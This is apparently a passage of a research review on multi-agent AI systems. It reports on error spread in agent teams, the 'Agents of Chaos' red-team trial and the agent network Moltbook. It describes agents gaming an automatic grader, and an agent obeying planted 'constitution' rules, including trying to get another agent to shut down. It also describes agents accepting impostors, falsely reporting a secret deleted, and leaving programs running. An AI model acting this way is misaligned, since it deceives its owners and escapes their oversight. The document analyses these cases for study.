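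Teams in which a coordinator or a peer checked the work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The coordinator helped most with errors in which an agent ignored something already established. These occurred at a rate of 8.3% in coordinated teams, 11.2% in peer-to-peer teams and 24.1% in independent ones. The extra links in hybrid teams led to misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% under a plain coordinator. A coordinator does catch errors, but the benefit is modest and much smaller than the fourfold gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

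In an independent team, no agent sees another's work, so one agent's mistake can't mislead the others or grow through feedback. Each agent adds its own mistakes to the final output, and nobody filters them out. Kim and colleagues describe these errors as cascading, which wrongly suggests a chain reaction.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one error anywhere spoils the result. The chance of a spoiled result is

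1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten agents each err independently in 5% of runs, all ten avoid errors in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. The other 40% contain at least one error, which is eight times the rate for a single agent.

If a checker catches a share *d* of the errors, an agent's mistake survives with probability *p*(1 − *d*), which replaces *p* in the formula. If the checker catches three errors in four, the rate of surviving errors is 1.25% per agent, and about 12% of runs contain an error.

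| Agents | Runs with an error, no checker | Runs with an error, checker catches 3 in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 30 | 79% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% |

The checker lets the operator run a team about four times as large at the same risk, but the problem returns in larger teams. The checker can also make mistakes. If it spoils 5% of the results while combining them, the risk for ten agents rises from 12% to 16%.

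Banu, who derives these formulas, shows that the amplification factor cannot exceed the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' teams had three workers, which is another reason not to use 17.2 in such a calculation. Banu reads their figures as ratios of failure rates, but warns that they support only the ordering of the two arrangements and are not values for *n* or *d*.

Once agents read each other's work, errors can also spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that when agents in common frameworks worked in a line, each passing its output to the next, a planted error moved along one agent at a time. When an agent received the same error from several others, the mentions reinforced each other, and above a branching number of 1 a single error could spread rapidly. Peer debate can therefore lead an agent either to catch a colleague's mistake or to adopt it. An operator can estimate which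 effect will dominate with the method in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which measures how each agent responds to a faulty input and combines the responses along the team's links. The method measures relative strength, so it is better at predicting which teams are more susceptible than at predicting any one outcome.

### When agents make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If all ten agents always erred together, only 5% of runs would contain an error instead of 40%. But in those runs every agent would give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

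Correlated errors do the most harm when the operator relies on agents to correct each other. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time, their vote is wrong at most 0.7% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when their errors coincide. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and that a vote among three runs gave almost no improvement.

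Mixing different models corrects fewer errors than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A coordinator has the same weakness if it runs on the same model as its workers. Suppose it would make half of the workers' mistakes itself, and so never notices them, and catches three in four of the rest. Ten agents then produce an error in 27% of runs instead of 12%. The evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates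 Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Where possible, a check that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, such as running the code, avoids the problem.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and doubted that much larger ones would work. Even three peers needed 26 turns, compared with seven for a single agent, and when the total budget was fixed, each additional agent left every agent a smaller share for reasoning.

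Part of that limit comes from how agents share information. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the diminishing returns to agents reading without limit what the others write. In its system, ScaleMAS, agents post findings to a shared datastore and nobody assigns jobs. Groups kept improving up to 128 agents. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an added agent that failed at every step, but that agent returned only error messages and so posted nothing. An agent that posted plausible falsehoods would be a harder test, as Yu and colleagues' fabricator shows. *s³* reports that training can also teach agents to cooperate, as groups trained together without set roles beat the same number of agents working alone on equal budgets.

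In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that a smoothly moving fluid, as the standard equations describe it, can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the agents were organised. On 1 September, staff started groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and write to members of their own group but not to other groups. Staff gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others that it doesn't.

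After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the new result in their prompts. They also pushed groups towards different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The winning group received such guidance and had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Here too a small result led to a very large effort, but people chose to expand that effort and could have stopped at any point. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues found agents coordinating over a message board that nobody had approved.

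OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work, or whether any of them directed the rest. The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is roughly 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, and 48,000 output tokens per message, so the agents evidently spent very little of their effort communicating. Most of the 50 million possible pairs of agents can never have exchanged a direct message.

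The result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because OpenAI wasn't holding the budget fixed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Large numbers of agents also help in a search for a proof in a way that they don't with financial reports, because thousands of failed attempts do no harm as long as one succeeds and somebody can recognise it. By the formula for errors, the chance of at least one success then grows with the number of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, 10,000 independent attempts would include a success 99.995% of the time. Real attempts by copies of one model are not independent, which is a good reason to push groups towards different approaches.

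Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and verifying that it was correct. So an error by any of the 10,000 agents could waste time but could not remain in the final proof. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many false leads spread among the agents before the proof was verified.

The agents also built on earlier work. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build such a breakdown with a force that was not smooth. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It denies having seen that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

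### A checker with a gap

An automatic check protects a group only if the agents can't get around it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematical problems without a coordinator. They shared a public board, private messages and a library to which the system added every solution that passed an automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

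In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could override a problem's notation and pass the grader with a trivial proof. The accepted solution, including the trick, went into the library, where every agent could read it. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the trick to pass the grader on the remaining 34 problems.

The method spread through the library, and the contest rules gave agents a reason to adopt it. Each solved problem left the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some agents that had hesitated then started cheating, which took more problems away from the others. This loop ended only because the problems ran out. DeepMind's researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters and 5% as converts, while 62% never noticed the cheating.

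Another 24% of the agents objected. They posted warnings, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one stopped working in protest. None of this had any effect, because agents could not remove a fraudulent solution from the library and the people who could have fixed the problem were not reading the bug reports during the run.

The same gap exists in principle for the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but, as Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to confirm that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. Many experts can take their time checking this for one famous theorem, but DeepMind's agents were submitting more than one false solution a minute.

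## A two-week trial of agents acting on email and chat

The experiments described so far each gave agents one kind of decision or task. In February 2026, researchers led from Northeastern University gave six agents email accounts, chat channels and their own computers, and invited colleagues to make them misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes sixteen cases from the trial, including several in which agents influenced each other.

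### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools, a scheduler and a lasting memory. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had a separate Discord server. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Wendler owned Ash and Flux, his colleague Andy owned Doug and Mira, another researcher owned Quinn, and Jarvis worked for a fictional owner.

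Each agent had a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. It could run any command there and edit any file, including the ones that held its own instructions. Its memory was also stored in text files, because a language model retains nothing between conversations. The agent wrote down what it would need, and OpenClaw put the most important files back into its prompt. The project's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) reports that Ash, Doug and Mira made 707 edits to their files in 22 days.

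OpenClaw also wakes an agent every half hour to check a to-do list and lets it schedule tasks for itself. Shapira and colleagues were surprised at how rarely the agents used these features without being told to. People started most of the activity, but nobody approved the agents' individual actions.

Twenty researchers took part over two weeks. The owners first had the agents introduce themselves to members of the laboratory by email. The researchers were then free to try to break the agents, and they impersonated owners, invented emergencies, applied emotional pressure and hid instructions in documents.

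The owners had central control, since they could shut down their agents at any time, but they used it late. In one case, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server as penance for publishing people's names without their consent. Ash had been promising to go for over an hour when its owner, Wendler, told it that it could stay, which ended the matter at once.

### Conversations that keep themselves going

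A careless instruction was enough to cause one loop. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered because the instruction didn't say when to stop. The owner eventually restricted it to unread emails.

An owner saw two agents answering each other, seemingly without end, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm led the researchers to try to cause a real loop between agents.

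They first asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux mistook its own posts for messages from a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare with the supposed copy. In this loop, a single agent's output came back to it as input. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and after about six minutes Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

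Next, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That instruction and an opening question about how agents coordinate were enough to keep the exchange going, because each reply contained a question that called for another reply. The agents went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

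The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The version that the researchers now publish with their logs puts the duration at about one hour, after which the agents themselves stopped the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. Even 60,000 tokens would have been a small amount, since Kim and colleagues' small teams used about as many in a dozen attempts at a task.

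While both agents obey such an instruction, each message produces exactly one more, so the branching number is 1 and the conversation neither grows nor dies out. If each agent had a 2% chance of not answering, the exchange would average 1/0.02 = 50 messages. If a third agent had the same instruction, every message would reach two others. The branching number would be 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, and the tenth round would contain more than 800 messages. Real agents would probably read several waiting messages together and answer them once, which would slow the growth, but testing the instruction on two agents would still not show how three behave.

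Staying silent is also hard for an agent. While the researcher was pressing Ash to leave, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. It had no way to ignore a message.

Some loops outlasted the conversation that started them. A researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and to watch it for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to stop later. But it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version. The programs would have kept using the owner's machine without posting anything, which made them harder to notice than a chat that won't end.

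### Agents that confirmed each other's reasoning

A researcher emailed Doug and Mira from a personal address, claiming to be Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both agents recognised the trick and refused. They then discussed it on Discord, where one praised the other for also recognising it, and both treated the matter as settled.

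The agents correctly judged the email false, but their check was worthless. They asked Andy's Discord account whether it was really Andy, and the reply was yes. A thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. The researcher then offered other forms of proof, such as photographs, but the agents rejected them all, so an owner who had really lost the account would have had no way to regain access.

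Shapira and colleagues call this an echo chamber, in which two agents that rely on the same flawed evidence strengthen each other's confidence. A single email started a loop of mutual approval that nothing inside the group ended. Andy, the only person who could have corrected the agents' reasoning, had no reason to because their conclusion was right.

The case is weak evidence of amplification, though the description is plausible. Both agents had rejected the email before they discussed it, and the discussion did not change either decision. Two copies of one model made the same mistake, as expected from the work on correlated errors. To show that the agents reinforced each other, the researchers would have needed a third agent that saw the email but not the conversation.

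### Harmful instructions that passed between agents

In another case, a researcher suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" together, a set of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it and later added harmful rules. Some applied only on invented holidays, which made them look less like orders. One rule required Ash to get other agents to shut down.

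Ash refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down, and removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. A 50% refusal rate offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. Even if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time, and an attacker who learns from refusals should do better.

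When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules, though nothing had told it to. Whoever controlled the document could now reach a second agent, Jarvis, without deceiving it directly. Ash could consult the document again in each new session, so one edit could affect behaviour for as long as the link stayed in memory. The researchers report no case of Jarvis obeying the rules or Flux shutting down, so the known chain of influence is one step long. Wendler could have stopped the document's influence by deleting the link, but only after noticing that a document outside the agent's machine had changed.

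A few days after the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Wendler and told Ash that an invented person was an urgent danger. Ash sent the warning to all its email contacts. According to the label on its session log, it contacted more than 52 agents. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, but its account there happened to be suspended. Within minutes, researchers wrote to ask what was going on.

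This was a broadcast from one agent, and the researchers did not track what the recipients did with it. Such a warning could keep spreading even if few recipients forwarded it. If each agent that forwards it sends it to 52 others, the branching number passes 1 when 2% of recipients forward it.

### When contact between agents helped

Doug and Mira also used their shared channel to warn each other. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Andy later reminded both to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity on Discord. Doug saw from Mira's summary that the same person was asking them both for the same things, and warned Mira that somebody was probing their systems. Mira asked Andy how cautious to be, then agreed with Doug and promised to refuse such requests.

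Here the amplification helped the owner, as one agent's suspicion became a policy for both agents. Shapira and colleagues looked for the new policy in Mira's memory files and found no lasting record of it. Mira might therefore have complied again in a later session, once the conversation was no longer in its prompt. Ash's memory file, in contrast, did contain the harmful constitution.

In another case, a researcher asked Doug to teach Mira to download scientific papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it. The two compared their setups, tried alternatives and found an address that worked. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can pass on unsafe practices in the same way, since these can also be shared as friendly advice.

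Ash also refused to start a chain when a researcher tried to get it to post a fake system announcement, which would have told any agent that read it to leak information and repeat a false alarm. Ash decoded the hidden text and identified its purpose. It also turned down more than 14 variations of other tricks meant to override its rules. These refusals are reassuring but not conclusive, because an agent that complied with 19% of attempts would still refuse 14 in a row about 5% of the time, and Ash accepted harmful rules when they arrived in a document it had helped to write.

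### Why the agents went wrong

Shapira and colleagues propose three causes and put most weight on the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable understanding of whom an agent serves and what it owes everyone else. A language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's email and another agent's advice as text in the same prompt, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

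In the clearest case, one of the researchers changed their Discord display name to match Wendler's. In a channel where Ash had seen this person before, it noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel without that history, Ash accepted the name, overwrote its own files and handed over administrative control. In a group, every agent that trusts Ash would then be taking advice from the impostor.

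The agents also had little sense of the limits of their competence. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined tasks and a level 3 agent also recognises when to hand over to a person. They judge that OpenClaw agents take actions suited to level 4 but have only a level 2 understanding. For example, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program, lost access to its mail and reported the secret deleted, although the email was still in the account on the provider's website. Such false reports are especially dangerous in a group because other agents may act on them.

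Lastly, the agents had no reliable way to reason privately. OpenClaw can hide a model's reasoning, but an agent may still reveal that reasoning in a file or post it in the wrong channel. Ash announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply silently by email, which revealed that there was a secret.

These explanations fit the cases, but the researchers did not test them by, say, giving half the agents a private workspace. The claim about competence also has an exception in the trial, where Mira asked Andy for guidance when unsure how cautious to be. The argument about instructions is the strongest of the three because it follows from how language models read text. Owners can still use software outside the model to check an account number or hold back a destructive command until they approve it. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent Discord number in the agent's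 instructions, but warn that this is harder when an agent works across many services.

### How far the evidence goes

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, which takes only one example, rather than estimate how often agents fail. Their tally of ten vulnerabilities and six cases of good behaviour is not a failure rate, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and Ash alone appears in eight of the sixteen cases. The trial also had no comparison group of agents that could not contact each other, so it cannot show how much the interaction added.

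The record has improved since the paper's first version. Wendler had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check the paper against the logs and build a website that links claims to them. The newer text shortens the nine-day exchange to an hour and says that Ash often refused to follow the constitution, where the first version said it "readily complied". It also adds that Mira's new policy left no trace in memory. The evidence on Doug and Mira still has a weakness, because the two agents supplied cleaned-up versions of their own session logs with little involvement from Andy. Readers can also check the Discord messages.

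On that website, Shapira (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, also objects to the paper's use of "failed experiments" for the six good cases. The attacks failed, but the agents did what their owners would have wanted.

OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted in Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, assumes "one trusted operator boundary", meaning the software is not meant to protect an agent from hostile people who share access to it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this advice, and describe their setup as homemade. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to OpenClaw used as its developers intend, but may be a fair guide to how people use it, since Futurism also reports that a security firm counted more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attack over the internet.

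The agents may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Doug told the researcher posing as Andy that it would not fall for social engineering if this was a test. According to Futurism, one agent learned from a web search that David Bau, a co-author, ran the laboratory, and another threatened to go to the press.

Newer models have replaced Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and may resist some of these tricks better, but later reports suggest that the general problem persists. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions, and that one attempt involved tricking a person into running malicious code. The same month, TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* described Claude agents disabling each other's accounts. Neither report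 replicates the trial, which would require running the same agents with and without a shared channel and counting the failures in each condition.

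## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Ash, the agent that sent a false warning to all its contacts, also tried to post it on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write the posts and people are supposed only to read them. The researchers in that trial owned all six agents, whereas the agents on Moltbook belong to many different owners.

### Origin and growth

Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 and says that AI wrote all of its code. The site works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, and each agent has a score called karma. Two days after the site opened, its front page listed 32,912 agents (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*), and the count soon passed 1.5 million. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March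 for an undisclosed sum, and the site is still running.

Most of the 1.5 million registered accounts never wrote a post or comment. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected posts and comments up to 6 October and found about 185,000 agents that had written any, roughly 12% of the total. These agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. In October, agents were still adding about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in.

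### How an agent takes part

To open an account, an owner sends the agent a link to a text file on Moltbook's server that contains the necessary commands. The agent then gives its owner a link to claim the account, which the owner does by posting a message on X. The file also has a line for the agent to add to its heartbeat, the list of recurring jobs that OpenClaw goes through on a schedule. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a second file from Moltbook and follows the steps in it, such as reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Moltbook first set this to at most every four hours, then changed it to every 30 minutes on 5 February.

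Willison warned that whoever controls the Moltbook website, whether its owner or an intruder, can send instructions to every agent that checks it.

An owner can switch off or reconfigure their own agent but can't control the others. Moltbook can suspend accounts, limit how often agents post and rewrite the file they download, but it can't see the private instructions that owners give their agents or stop an agent from acting elsewhere. In its first days, the site had almost no human moderation. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, Schlicht said that his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and made the announcements.

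The site has some power over agents through its files. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared 41 archived copies of these files with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. After the site set limits for new agents on 8 February, the average newcomer's first-day actions fell from 33 to four. Advice had much less effect: the instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but 97% of comments never got a vote. When the site made upvoting an explicit step around 1 March, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

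Zerhoudi and colleagues also credit a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community with an 83% fall in such posts, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But they also report that cryptocurrency's share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that other posts there fell by about 79% at the same time, so most of the drop would probably have happened without the ban.

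The example posts in the files may have mattered more than the rules. They all used the community "general", and 63% of all posts ended up there. Nearly two thirds of the posts in "general" were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens, so the examples can explain only part of the crowding. Any agents that followed the examples were responding to a common signal rather than to each other.

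### Religions, manifestos and private languages

Moltbook became famous for posts that looked like the beginnings of a culture. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* describes one agent's complaint that people were taking screenshots of the agents' conversations, and another's manifesto for a "total purge" of humanity. Several agents proposed a language that only agents would understand. One alarmed reader on X took this as a plan for private communication without human oversight. Another set of posts concerned Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and moulting. Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained* reproduces a message in which an owner claims that his agent designed the faith, its theology and its website while he slept, and that he woke up to 43 prophets. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible thing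 resembling a science-fiction takeoff that he had seen recently, and later called it a dumpster fire.

The screenshots probably started a feedback loop through people, in which strange posts drew attention on X, the attention brought in more owners, and some of them wanted strange posts from their own agents. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose more than 1,800% within a day, so some people also had a financial reason to keep the attention coming.

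### How many people stood behind the agents

At the end of January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could use a simple program to register huge numbers of agents, or post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request, and the site could not check whether an AI was involved. Outsiders could also take over any account and edit any post, including posts that thousands of agents would then read. Moltbook closed these holes within hours of Wiz's report. It also went offline for a time and reset every agent's access key, and posting resumed on 3 February.

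The typical agent that posts seems to have its own owner, although one person can hold several X accounts. By early March, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which had more than one agent. *MoltGraph* (2026) found one X account with 2,328 agents, while the next largest had four. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which may be fair for the registered accounts, but most of those never posted.

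Knowing the number of owners doesn't tell us who wrote the posts. On 25 February Moltbook introduced a mathematical puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became public, but people could get past it by giving it to an AI. Over the next week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, but the site had also loosened its rules on following other agents, so the puzzle's effect is unclear.

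### Separating scheduled posts from prompted ones

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to identify human influence from the timing of agents' posts. An agent that acts only when its schedule wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent whose owner prompts it should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give a ratio of around 1.5.

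Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in between.

Li then traced six well-known themes to their earliest posts. Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and cryptocurrency promotion began with agents that posted irregularly, and calls against humanity began with a moderately regular poster. Writing about "my human" matched a suggestion in Moltbook's files, and the origin of the secret languages was unclear. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and most became much rarer after the outage. Li concludes that Crustafarianism, the manifestos and the claims of consciousness were probably human performances.

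The evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li could apply the timing test to only four of the six originators. If those four had been drawn at random from the agents in the study, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous. The themes may also have become rarer because they went out of fashion.

The test probably overcounts human influence too, because Moltbook changed its schedule midway through the study. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for another five would score 1.24, enough to count as human-influenced. Scripts can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents, one of which acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person.

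Li uses the outage to confirm the method. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that people brought their agents back first. But Li also writes in the same paper that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, and puts the autonomous share at 47.9% over the first few days. Because Moltbook had reset every key, both kinds of agent needed a person to reconnect them.

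Li acknowledges having no sample of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, which would be the proper check. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that public posts alone cannot show how far agents act on their own decisions.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners of Moltbook agents and interviewed 11. Of the 53, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner had set up an agent to discuss affordable food, noticed that it kept responding to the same things, and widened its subject to finance. An agent that posts on a schedule may still reflect its owner's latest decision, so a strict division between autonomous and human-directed agents is misleading. The surveyed owners had unusually distinctive agents and may intervene more than most.

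### How attention concentrates

Attention on Moltbook is very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found many patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attract very large discussions while most attract almost none, and a ten-hour-old post gets new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. But upvotes increase less with comments than they do on Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many.

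These patterns can arise without any agent judging quality. A feed that ranks posts by score shows popular posts to more agents, whose comments and votes then keep those posts popular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (0.06) but a moderate one with its number of comments (0.32), which fits such a loop. Karma is even less informative about quality. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues believe that the top accounts received their karma from outside instead of earning it.

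Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on 5 February. These made up 32% of all comments posted up to the end of that day. When two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This is much better evidence of human direction than an irregular schedule, because independent agents would be unlikely to keep commenting on the same posts seconds apart. The four accounts had almost stopped commenting by the next day.

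### Whether agents influence each other

If agents' replies on Moltbook prompt further replies in a cascade, large discussions should be deep, with long chains of replies, as well as having many direct replies to the post. When each comment draws one reply on average, a discussion with ten times as many comments is about three times as deep. De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook it is only about a quarter deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had three comments. Their analysis leaves out discussions with 100 or more comments, which contain about 62% of all comments.

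Agents also rarely return to a conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of agents that posted never commented under their own posts. When one agent had replied to another, the other had replied back only 3.3% of the time, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which uses data up to the end of July, also reports that agents return replies less than Reddit users do, so the pattern wasn't limited to the early weeks. There are exceptions, such as a pair in *MoltGraph* that exchanged 260 replies.

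In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for influence in the content of posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked how these numbers changed. The average post quickly settled into a stable mix of subjects, while individual posts remained varied. Agents hardly adapted to votes or to the agents they interacted with, and none stayed influential for long.

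Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents in *MoltNet* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt the norms of particular communities and enforce them on others. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as influence. An agent that reads a community's recent posts before writing has them in its prompt, so it can copy their format without changing its behaviour anywhere else. Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sign of norms about subject matter. Of the 863 communities with enough posts to judge, 92.5% mixed nearly all topics, including a chess community whose posts covered a wide range of subjects but not chess.

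Over longer periods, agents become more alike, but slowly. Lai and colleagues measured how far apart posts are in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In a single week, one agent's posts were 0.49 apart on average, against 0.79 for a Reddit user's. During an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own posts fell by about 0.013 a week. The distance between its posts and the most similar posts by other agents fell by only 0.0024 a week. Agents therefore mostly narrowed towards their own habits, and there is much less evidence that they copied each other.

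### Harmful and manipulative posts

Two studies classified a large share of Moltbook's content as harmful. *When Agents Talk* (2026) counts 18% of 228,684 posts, including attempts to steal passwords and to get other agents to run commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 27.6% of 2.5 million posts and comments. However, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured less toxicity on Moltbook than in human discussions on Reddit. The results are compatible because the first two studies define harm much more broadly than toxicity. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' count, only 3.1% of all content is harassment and insults, while 17.3% is manipulative, a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric.

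Much of the harm came from flooding. *When Agents Talk* identifies two coordinated spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, half of what the site now receives in a day. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of the harmful content that Zerhoudi and colleagues found. The accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so voting did not restrain them.

There is less evidence that harmful posts spread from agent to agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that only 29.8% of toxic comments appear under toxic posts, and infer that most toxicity comes from the commenters and not from what they reply to. But only 3.1% of all items are toxic, so if comments were unrelated to the posts above them, only about 3% of toxic comments would appear under toxic posts. So toxic comments do cluster under toxic posts, though this may be because subjects such as politics attract hostility in both.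 These studies also count what agents posted, not how many obeyed a malicious instruction.

### A society or an echo

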